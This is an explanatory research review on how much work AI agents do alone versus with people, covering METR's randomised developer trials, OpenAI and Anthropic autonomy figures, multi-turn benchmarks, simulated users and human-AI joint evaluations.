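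METR doesn't treat this as strong evidence that agents have shallower ideas than people. All four agent records imported or adapted existing techniques, but so did most recent human records. Only about a third of records since early 2025 have introduced an invention, so four chosen at random would include none about 20% of the time. Shallow ideas can also be valuable. Shallow and moderate contributions together account for roughly a 21-fold speedup, while deeper ones account for a factor of only about 1.5. One agent also discovered that the code had been ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months.

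It is also unclear how much credit the agents deserve for those four records. Each has a human co-contributor, and METR could not tell how closely that person had directed the agent or how many attempts had failed first. Failed human attempts aren't recorded either. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR later interviewed two of the most active contributors and found that most of the time had gone into ideas that didn't work. The interviews and a model's estimates both suggested about 16 hours of human work for each 1% speedup.

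Agents have since made more progress on their own. For Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Codex and Claude Code spent two weeks that spring on a version of the competition that counts training steps and allows changes mainly to the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the model during training. After about 10,000 runs between them, both beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps, and Claude Code reached 2,930. In a later comparison by Prime Intellect, Claude Fable 5 cut the count from 3,290 steps to 2,726. The human record in that comparison was 2,600, so the agent closed 82% of the gap between its starting point and the record.

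People had set the goal and the rules in advance, and a single number showed whether each attempt had worked. The same was true of a safety research project that Anthropic describes, on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, where people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Two researchers spent about a week on it and recovered 23% of the performance lost by relying on the weak supervisor. A group of Claude agents designed every experiment themselves and recovered 97% over 800 hours of combined work, though the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Agents may need very little from people during the work itself if they have a goal and a reliable score.

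### How much research do agents do without help?

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own work agents do. Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code launched in February 2025. Engineers still direct and review what Claude writes, so the figure doesn't measure what the model can do alone. Because it counts lines of code, it also doesn't measure how much faster research is going, which is the subject of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

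OpenAI's figures come closer to measuring what agents do without help. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that by November OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes data from earlier in the year on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. More than half of the successful tasks had needed at least one human intervention. If 80% of such tasks succeeded, for instance, the agent would have completed fewer than 40% without intervention. Reporting only the 80% would make the agent look at least twice as autonomous as it was. But some of the interventions may have been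 unnecessary, in which case the agent could have finished more of the tasks alone.

In the same data, agents rarely did high-level planning. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up or deploy a system. Some of those decisions may stay with people however good models get, because a company may want a person to be responsible for deploying a system even if a model would choose just as well.

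### Where unaided models still fall short

Tests of models without human help suggest that people keep the planning partly because models still do some of it poorly. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, however, it made poor choices about how to measure success and which information to prioritise. Users of Claude Code mostly make these sorts of planning decisions themselves.

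METR expanded its tests in November, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. Newsroom America summarises them in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models continued to improve rapidly on tasks whose answers a computer can check, but they did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

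The result on designing tests would mean more with a human comparison, since METR's staff might reject most proposals from people too. But training methods could plausibly explain a gap between models and people. Developers train models partly by rewarding success, which works well when a program can check an answer immediately. Rewarding a good choice of research direction is much harder, because nobody may know for months whether it was good. If this is the main cause, better ways of training judgement could quickly shrink the human contribution.

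Even in programming, passing the tests may not be enough. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with automatic tests. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' solutions that passed. METR points out that further human feedback might have made more of them acceptable. A person who says what is wrong with such a solution contributes something the benchmark score doesn't measure.

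The research group Epoch AI ran a broader test on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including newer versions of those two, and none met the standard for an employee.

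When a model scores 65%, the work left for a person depends on which criteria the model missed, and may be more or less than 35% of the task. If a chart has the right data but an unclear title, an employee can fix the title in a minute. If the model has planned a research project around the wrong question, the employee may have to start again, even if the plan meets most of the other criteria. To measure the remaining work, Epoch would need to have employees finish the models' drafts and compare the time that takes with the time they need to do the whole task themselves.

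## What have randomised trials with programmers and researchers found?

In a randomised trial, chance decides who works with AI or which tasks they use it for, so researchers can compare times and scores fairly. In early 2025, AI tools made experienced programmers slower. By early 2026 they probably made such programmers faster, but METR's follow-up trial couldn't establish by how much. In another trial, IT apprentices with ChatGPT scored far higher than apprentices without it. Most of these trials measure uplift, the difference between work done with and without AI. A more recent pilot compares people working with two different models. These studies provide much less evidence about what the models could have done alone.

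### METR's early-2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's trial with 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on their project for five years on average. Each programmer listed tasks that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

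The trial estimated this quantity:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). Almost everyone had expected them to take less time.

| | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
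| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers believed afterwards that AI had cut the time to 80 minutes, when it had raised it to 119. People can therefore misjudge whether AI helped them at all, as well as how much.

Developers who were allowed to use AI could also choose not to. If they had always known when it would save time, having the option would not have slowed them down, so part of the slowdown came from skilled developers misjudging when to use it. That judgment is part of what a person contributes to joint work with a model.

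Some earlier trials found large speedups, including 56% and 21%, but on tasks that researchers had made up. In the trial that found 56%, programmers wrote a very basic web server that had to pass tests they could see. Becker and colleagues point out that this is unlike most programming and probably similar to much of what the models saw in training. Their own trial is biased the other way, because its programmers knew their code extremely well and had to meet high standards, which made it harder for AI to speed them up. They caution against applying the result to other settings or later models.

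### What correction costs

The developers usually recorded their screens, and the researchers labelled 143 hours of recordings to see how the developers spent their time. With AI, they spent less time writing code and searching for information, and more time prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output.

A simple calculation shows how those costs can outweigh the benefit. Suppose a task takes T minutes by hand, and prompting, waiting and reviewing take c minutes. The AI's draft is usable with probability q. If it isn't, the developer throws it away and does the task by hand. The expected time with AI is

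c + (1 − q)T

so trying the AI saves time only if q is greater than c/T. If the task takes 120 minutes by hand and the AI costs 60 minutes of attention, the draft has to be usable more than half the time. With a model that succeeds 30% of the time, the average task takes 144 minutes, which is 20% longer than doing it by hand. With one that succeeds 60% of the time, it takes 108.

A newcomer who needs 360 minutes to do the same task by hand saves time even with the 30% model, because the average falls to 312 minutes. This generously assumes that the newcomer can review a draft as quickly and as well as the expert. Still, the same model with the same error rate can slow down one person and speed up another because they take different amounts of time to do the task by hand.

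METR also ran an AI agent by itself on a small set of tasks from the trial. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review. The developers got nearly all of their work merged, or accepted into the project. The gain over the model alone was therefore large, even though the uplift in speed was negative, meaning that the developers worked more slowly with AI than without it.

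This check also helps to explain why benchmarks had suggested better performance. METR had estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had about a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take people roughly an hour. METR's *Research Update* (2025) suggests that such estimates may overstate a model's usefulness because they rely on automatic scoring, while much real work has requirements that tests don't check.

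The 19% figure may not include all the time spent on correction. Another developer usually reviewed each piece of work, and METR counted the time the author spent responding to that review but not the reviewer's own time. If AI makes code quicker to write but harder to review, a trial like this would miss the reviewers' extra time. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites some evidence for this in data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that tracks software teams' work. Individual developers continued to produce more with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than their output. Nobody assigned AI to these teams at random, so other changes in how they worked may be partly responsible.

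### Why the follow-up trial is hard to interpret

In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with newer tools, including coding agents. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026 METR (2026) published these raw estimates:

| | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
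| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the new intervals include zero, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) gives a more serious reason for doubt. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so those who expected the most from it were more likely to stay out of the trial. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse.

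Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had not submitted certain tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two.

A trial can miss much of the time AI saves if developers choose which tasks to submit. Suppose a developer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5% of the time, and two five-hour tasks that AI cuts to one hour each. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial will measure a saving of 5%. Over all ten tasks, AI would cut the work from 26 hours to about 17, a saving of roughly a third. Randomisation doesn't help, because it happens after the developer has chosen the tasks.

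METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup, and that developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before. That seems right, but the speedup was not necessarily enormous. The missing tasks and people appeared to be a minority, and the evidence that they would have shown large savings comes mostly from developers' own estimates, which had the wrong sign in the first trial.

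Other problems affected the tasks that did enter the trial. Some developers worked on something unrelated while an agent ran, and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. Some wrote more tests or documentation when they had AI, so the finished work was not the same as it would have been without AI. Some were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one developer finished none of them. If people mostly abandoned the slowest of these tasks, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it was.

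Even with perfect cooperation, the answer would depend on whose tasks the researchers counted. In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) distinguishes the tasks people would do in a typical day without AI ("old tasks") from those they do once they have it ("new tasks"), and argues that

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

A large speedup on work that nobody would otherwise have done can make the benefit of AI look larger than it is. Suppose a programmer used to spend all eight hours of the day fixing bugs. If AI makes bug fixing 1.25 times as fast and building prototypes ten times as fast, the programmer might now spend half the day on each. The uplift on the old tasks is 1.25, but the new day's work would have taken 45 hours without AI (5 of bug fixing and 40 of prototyping), an uplift of 5.6. The true gain in value lies somewhere in between, because the programmer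 had never considered those prototypes worth 40 hours. METR (2026) therefore asked people about speed and value separately in a survey published in May.

### A fixed task with two different models

METR's next design avoids some of these problems by giving everyone the same task and letting everyone use AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active human time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6.

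In the pilot, people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times. Participants couldn't hold back tasks that they preferred to do with AI, and developers who refuse to work without it had less reason to stay away. However, the pilot doesn't measure uplift as the earlier trials did, because nobody in the comparison worked without a model.

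It doesn't measure the human's share either. With invented figures for how much each team, and each model alone, could cut the script's running time, the same difference between the teams could arise in two very different ways:

| | If the models could do most of it alone | If the models needed people |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 alone | 50% | 10% |
| People with Opus 4.6 | 60% | 60% |
| Fable 5 alone | 63% | 10% |
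| People with Fable 5 | 65% | 65% |
| People's gain over Opus 4.6 alone | 10 points | 50 points |
| People's gain over Fable 5 alone | 2 points | 55 points |

In both columns, replacing Opus 4.6 with Fable 5 adds five points to the joint result. In the left column, people add little when they work with the better model, while in the right column they add slightly more than they did with Opus 4.6. The pilot's comparison estimates how much a team's result changes when only the model changes. To tell the two columns apart, METR would also need each model's score on the same script without human help. It has compared people and agents on fixed tasks before. For RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks, Wijk, Lin and colleagues collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts.

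A 1.8-fold speedup may also correspond to a small difference in results, because optimisation often starts with easy gains and then slows down. Suppose people with Opus 4.6 had cut the running time by 55% after 4.4 hours and by 60% after eight, while people with Fable 5 were always five points ahead. The Fable 5 group would reach 60% after 4.4 hours, so their five-point lead would amount to a 1.8-fold speedup. On a task where progress was steadier, the same lead would save much less time.

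The measure also counts only the hours a person worked. A model that can do more useful work while the person is away will look faster, even if the whole project takes just as many days. This saves human labour, but it may use more computing time.

METR calls the study a pilot and published it as an unpolished note, which had less review than its research posts. The choice of task is a bigger limitation. A faster script is easy to recognise because one can time it, and METR's other tests in November suggest that models do best when a computer can check the result. The 1.8 figure might not hold for work that is harder to check, such as choosing a research question or interpreting an ambiguous experiment.

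### When developers lost access to Fable 5

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) made a similar comparison in ordinary work, using a 19-day suspension of Fable 5. A US export-control directive cut off access on 12 June 2026, three days after the model became available. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. The study followed 297 Fable 5 users through the suspension, with 8,908 developers who had never used the model as a control group. It was a natural experiment rather than a randomised trial, since neither the users nor the researcher chose when access would end.

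The outcome was the share of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) merged within seven days. Hua took the change in this share among Fable 5 users and subtracted the change among the other developers, which removes the effect of anything that affected both groups, such as holidays. Access to Fable 5 raised the share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (interval −1.4 to +4.3). Across five other model upgrades in 2026, the share changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2).

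The apparent conflict with METR's pilot arises because the two measure different things. Before Fable 5 came out, its future users already had 93% of their pull requests merged within a week, so no model could have raised that rate by more than seven percentage points. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developers who opened them did 95% of the merging. A merge therefore mostly showed that the developer was satisfied, and did not measure how long the work had taken.

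People may also have made up for the weaker model. If a developer with Opus 4.8 spent an extra hour correcting its code and then merged it as usual, the joint result would look the same even though the person had contributed more. Hua found no sign that the Fable 5 users slowed down. They opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. However, these counts had no reliable control group and don't measure how many hours people worked. Opus 4.8 is also newer than the Opus 4.6 in METR's pilot, so the developers may have lost less by switching. The data are good evidence that the upgrade did not noticeably change how often people merged their work, but much weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title.

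### Apprentices and tasks beyond their training

Experienced programmers can usually finish a task without AI, so trials with them mainly measure how long they take. For people with less training, the question is often whether they can do the task at all. Brosch, Langer and colleagues tested this in *Task Expansion with Generative AI* with 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools. They randomly gave some apprentices ChatGPT Pro accounts and had the others work without the internet, as in their vocational exams. Each apprentice did one task from the curriculum and two beyond it that required the skills of an early-career software or network engineer.

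AI raised scores by 26 to 44 percentage points across the three tasks, roughly doubling them. The gains were 26 to 31 points on the two tasks beyond the curriculum. Scores rose partly because apprentices attempted work they would otherwise have left blank, but among those who submitted an answer, apprentices with AI still scored higher.

The contrast with METR's first trial fits the earlier calculation, in which a person who would work slowly without the model gains even from an unreliable one. But the two trials differed in more than the participants' expertise. They used different AI tools, and the apprentices earned points on set tasks while METR's developers had to meet their projects' demanding standards. The apprentices in the control group also had no internet, so the gain would presumably have been smaller if they could have used a search engine. Within the apprentice trial, the largest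 gain came on the task from the curriculum, which suggests that existing knowledge can help people benefit from AI as well as reduce their need for it.

These gains also don't show how much the apprentices contributed, since that depends in part on how well ChatGPT would have done the written tasks alone. Some evidence suggests, though, that the apprentices did more than copy. After each task they answered four questions about the material without AI, and those who had used ChatGPT did no worse overall and better on several tasks. Apprentices who rated themselves as better at using AI also tended to gain more from it, although the researchers did not assign that skill at random. The questions came immediately after each task, so they can't show how understanding changes over months of relying on AI. Brosch and colleagues mention a three-month experiment with patent lawyers in which AI helped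 junior lawyers most while they used it, but only the senior lawyers did better without it afterwards.

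## Do multi-turn benchmarks test the model or its user?

Multi-turn benchmarks test both the model and whoever plays its user, and changing only the user can move the score by more than ten percentage points. Researchers can still learn a good deal about the model if the benchmark's designers control what the user knows and may say, and also test the model without a user.

### How an interactive benchmark works

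A typical example is tau-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents. Each task has a written instruction for the customer (such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle), a database of flights or orders, and company policies that the agent must follow. A language model plays the customer, and the agent uses tools to look up and change records. At the end, a program compares the database with the expected result and gives a score of one or zero.

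The most important rules concern what the user knows, because a user who knows the answer can leak it through corrections. Suppose a model guesses blindly on a question with four options, and the user says "wrong, try again" after every miss. The model has a 25% chance of being right on the first attempt, 50% within two, 75% within three and 100% within four. On open-ended tasks, an explanation can leak even more. The analyst who explained how refunds work gave the agent the hardest part of the diagnosis, and a simulated analyst who had read the solution could do that on every task.

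MINT, a 2023 benchmark, used GPT-4 to simulate a user who commented on other models' attempts. The comments raised success rates by 2 to 17 percentage points. Some of that gain presumably reflects GPT-4's ability to solve the problems rather than the other models' ability to use advice.

A user can give away part of the solution without correcting anything. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, used a language model to break multi-step questions into clues that a user would reveal one by one. The language model sometimes put an intermediate answer into a clue, or turned a clue into the next sub-question. One question depended on who voices the cartoon character Glenn Quagmire. A user who asks that directly has done part of the tested model's planning, but mentioning a show "created by whoever does the voice" leaves that planning to the model. Handa and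 Azad tightened the rules for writing clues and had people review all 750 sets.

### Splitting one instruction across several turns

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) mostly avoids this problem because its simulated user never comments on the model's answers. The paper splits each of 600 instructions into pieces, using existing tests of programming, database queries, software commands, arithmetic, table captions and summaries.

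In one arithmetic problem, Jay wants 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready, and gives the rate, the target and the melting in later messages. If the model answers after receiving the rate and the target but not the melting, it will give three hours. The user then mentions that some snowballs melt, without objecting to the earlier answer, and the model has to detect that its answer is no longer correct.

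GPT-4o-mini plays the user and reveals at most one piece per turn, choosing whichever fits the conversation. The run ends when the model gives a correct answer or the user has nothing left to reveal. The user never corrects the model, so the test measures whether the model can recover from its early mistakes on its own. As a control, each model also received all the pieces at once as a list.

They tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations, and every model did worse on every task when the instruction was split. On average, the models lost 39% of their original score. With the list they lost only about 5%, so the rewording explains little of the fall. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models at the time, had these scores out of 100:

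| Task | Original instruction | All pieces at once | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 97 | 96 | 68 |
| Database queries | 97 | 95 | 44 |
| Software commands | 98 | 98 | 36 |
| Table captions | 55 | 57 | 46 |
| Arithmetic | 90 | 89 | 64 |
| Summaries | 31 | 32 | 25 |

Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times, which let them separate two kinds of loss. For a given instruction,

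aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

A model that scores 60 on every run and one that scores 100 on six runs and 0 on four have the same average. The first has an aptitude (its score on good runs) of 60 and an unreliability (the gap between its good and bad runs) of 0, while the second has 100 for both. When the instruction was split, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%, leaving a gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs of the same instruction. The models could often still do the task, but a user could not rely on them to do it. Even with the randomness in their output reduced to a minimum, the gap was around 30 points.

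The researchers trace the problem to the models' tendency to answer too early, fill gaps with assumptions, rely on their own earlier wrong answers and give too little weight to the middle of the conversation.

Few people reveal facts as slowly as Laban and colleagues' simulated user, which they acknowledge can seem adversarial. However, when they tested two models with the instruction split into fewer pieces, both became much less reliable even with only two pieces. The scoring also favours the split version, because a model can succeed on any of several attempts but gets only one attempt when it receives the full instruction.

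The most useful result for separating the model's contribution from the user's comes from a small follow-up in which the user repeated information. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93 when it received the full instruction at once and 59 when the instruction was split across messages. It scored 65 when the user repeated all the earlier facts in every message and 77 when the user restated everything once at the end. The final summary recovered about half of the loss without adding facts or pointing out errors, so a count of corrections would miss the user's contribution.

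### Do newer models still get lost?

The paper won an award at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026. In *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) say the committee discussed concerns about the paper's dated models but considered its conclusions still relevant. Later experiments mostly support that judgement, although the losses are smaller.

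According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on newer models and found that the average loss had fallen from 39% to 33%. On Python programming, some models lost only 10% to 20%. Li and colleagues, who studied the effect of removing a model's own replies from a conversation, also reran the test. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 14 points out of 100 and Grok 4.5 lost 16, compared with 19 for GPT-4o. Grok 4.5 had the highest score with full instructions but not the smallest loss, so doing well with complete instructions does not guarantee doing well in conversation.

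Handa and Azad tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on questions that require combining several facts. The models lost 17% of their score without access to documents and 12% with a search system that used the whole conversation. Neither rerun includes the strongest models of late 2026, so the current gap may be even smaller.

Real users also change their minds, so a model has to discard old instructions as well as collect new ones. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tested this with models including GPT 5.1 and 5.5, and found that they lost up to roughly 30% of their single-turn accuracy.

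Researchers disagree about whether such losses show a lack of capability. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes them to a breakdown between user and model, in which the model misreads what the user wants. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) provides some support for this. Chen, Wu and Leskovec trained small models to respond to instructions split across turns the way those models already respond to complete instructions. The trained models reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance without learning from any stronger model, so they must already have had most of the competence they needed.

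That is good evidence that the models could do the tasks, although coping with incomplete instructions is also an ability. Li and colleagues found that replacing all of a model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" raised scores on software commands by 22 points and lowered them on programming by 13. Earlier drafts seem to mislead a model on some tasks and help it on others.

### What happens with real users

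Laban's simulated user always reveals everything the model needs, but real people may not. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, into conversations with real people. Riedl and Weidmann fitted their statistical model to data from this study. Participants saw a question and had to chat with an unnamed chatbot before answering, but could write whatever they liked. They earned ten cents for each correct answer.

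The researchers also gave each question to the models alone, 50 times, in two ways. A model's accuracy differed from that of people using it by an average of 21 percentage points when it had to reply with a single letter, as many benchmarks require, and by 10 points when it could write freely. On individual questions, the correlation between the model's free-text accuracy and joint accuracy was only about 0.45, compared with around 0.9 if talking to a person had made no difference.

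Only 34% of conversations resembled the benchmark, with the person copying or closely rephrasing the question and submitting the model's answer. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer even though GPT-4o alone had answered the question correctly all 50 times. GPT-4o gave the person the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, so in most of them the person had no correct answer to accept or reject. Often the person had asked a related but different question and left out something essential.

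People's messages could also help GPT-4o answer correctly. When people correctly answered questions with GPT-4o that it almost always got wrong alone, GPT-4o supplied the correct answer in 49% of conversations. In some of the others, the person recognised GPT-4o's mistake and chose the right answer.

With GPT-4o, joint accuracy was lower than the model's free-text accuracy on 57% of questions and higher on 15%. This seems to contradict Riedl and Weidmann's finding that pairs outperformed GPT-4o in the same dataset. The choice of baseline could explain the difference. GPT-4o gets only about half of high-school mathematics questions right when it must answer with a single letter, but does much better when it can write out its reasoning. A restrictive answer format can therefore make people appear to add more than they do.

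In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, models named relevant conditions far more often alone than with users, but the gap was much smaller when the task was to choose what the patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The models alone chose correctly 56.3% of the time, while their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as people without a model. The models were far better at identifying likely conditions than at judging their urgency, so even a perfect conversation would have left many patients with poor advice.

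A model's exam scores predicted little about how well people did when using it. Bean and colleagues picked 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions as their scenarios. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. Small differences between messages also mattered. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Laban and colleagues measured this kind of unreliability, but the consequences here are much worse.

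### How simulated users differ from people

Bean and colleagues also repeated their experiment with a language model in place of each participant. The simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their results varied less. Those results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard. A developer who had tested the chatbots only on simulated patients would have missed the main problem.

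The most detailed comparison of human and simulated users is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 451 recruited participants and 31 simulators played the customers in 165 tau-bench tasks, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

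Simulated customers tend to give full details at once, such as a name, an email address and an order number, where a person might only mention wanting to return something. Simulated customers are also more patient. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. It also complained less than people did and more often simply changed its approach. An agent tested only with simulated customers therefore faces fewer vague requests and less of the blunt pushback that might alert it to a mistake.

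Taking a fixed amount off every simulated score would not reliably correct for the error that simulated users introduce, because the error varies. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on tau-bench's shopping tasks. The agent's scores with simulated users were too high on moderately difficult tasks and too low on hard ones. Its success rate also varied by up to nine points depending on which model played the user. The simulations fitted speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English worst, so a single correction would also be wrong for some groups of people.

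Making simulated users more realistic is difficult but possible. When Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings, their overall measure of realism fell from 71 to 65 out of 100. Chang and colleagues instead trained a simulator on real ChatBench conversations, which raised the correlation between simulated and real joint accuracy on new questions from about 0.4 to 0.64. That still leaves more than half of the variation between questions unexplained.

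The final check can be wrong too. The people who had played the customer judged the task successful in 71% of the cases that tau-bench's program recorded as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it recorded as successes. Some of these disagreements may be the customers' mistakes, since they could not see the whole database. But an agent that correctly refuses a forbidden request can also receive the same score as one that completes a booking, so the score doesn't show what each did.

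### When the user can also act

In tau-bench, only the agent can change anything. Its successor, tau2-bench, adds technical-support tasks in which the customer controls a phone and the agent has to explain what to do, such as turning off airplane mode. It also has a version without a customer, in which the agent controls everything. Agents do considerably better in that version, and the difference is an estimate of how much worse they do when they have to work through someone else. A test of this kind could cover the step in the pipeline session where the analyst had to plug in a backup drive.

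A solo test is also needed to interpret how often an agent involves a person. In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a small maze in which an agent and a person each control a figure, and the pair succeeds when either figure reaches the target. On each turn the agent can move its own figure or give the move to the person, with or without suggesting a direction. The researchers varied which figure started closer to the target and also tested each agent in mazes without a partner.

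| Agent | Mazes finished alone | First move given to the person when the agent was closer | When both were equally close | When the person was closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

Averaged over the three starting positions, GPT 5.6 Sol gave away 27.5% of first moves. An agent that gave away the same share at random would often keep the move when the person was better placed. Command R's higher average of 42.5% is weak evidence of a greater willingness to collaborate, because the model could rarely finish a maze alone and was no more likely to involve the person when they were closer than when the two were level. The solo score and the breakdown by position can distinguish good delegation from weak ability, but the overall rate of human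 involvement cannot.

The evidence is limited because the study covered only four models and the human players were four of the paper's authors. The person also contributed little knowledge. The agent could see the whole maze while the person saw only the area nearby, and whenever an agent gave the person the first move, it also suggested a direction. In most real work, people are involved because they know something the agent doesn't, and nobody can calculate in advance who is closer to the answer.

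### The case for testing people and models together

Andreas Haupt and Erik Brynjolfsson argued in a 2025 position paper that researchers should use "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI systems solve tasks together, much more than they do now. Developers tend to improve whatever benchmarks measure, so tests of AI alone encourage them to build systems that replace people. Joint tests would reward systems that help people, and would directly measure, for example, whether a person can understand and use the output. They can also include harder and more realistic tasks than a model could attempt alone.

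The main objection is that a joint score mixes the model's ability with the user's. ChatBench found that GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B were 25 points apart when they answered freely on their own, but only five to nine points apart when people used them. The smaller gap is the relevant one for a company choosing a chatbot for its staff, but it hides most of the difference between the two models from someone tracking what AI systems can do. Joint scores could also rise over time because people got better at using AI, even if the models stayed the same.

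This is a good reason to keep testing models alone, but joint tests are still necessary. Chang and colleagues tried to predict joint accuracy on each question from the person's and the model's solo scores, and the predictions had a correlation of only 0.55 to 0.63 with the real results. Solo scores are therefore not enough to work out how well a person and a model will do together, so joint tests with real people are needed to measure it.

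## What happens when novices attempt biology tasks with a model's help?

People with little biology training answer far more biology questions correctly on a computer when a language model helps them, though often fewer than the model would answer correctly alone. In a laboratory, the models of mid-2025 helped them much less, and possibly not at all. These findings come from two studies published in February 2026, both of which investigated whether models could help people misuse biology. The results also show how well people and models work together when the person knows too little to spot most of the model's mistakes.

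### Biology questions on a screen

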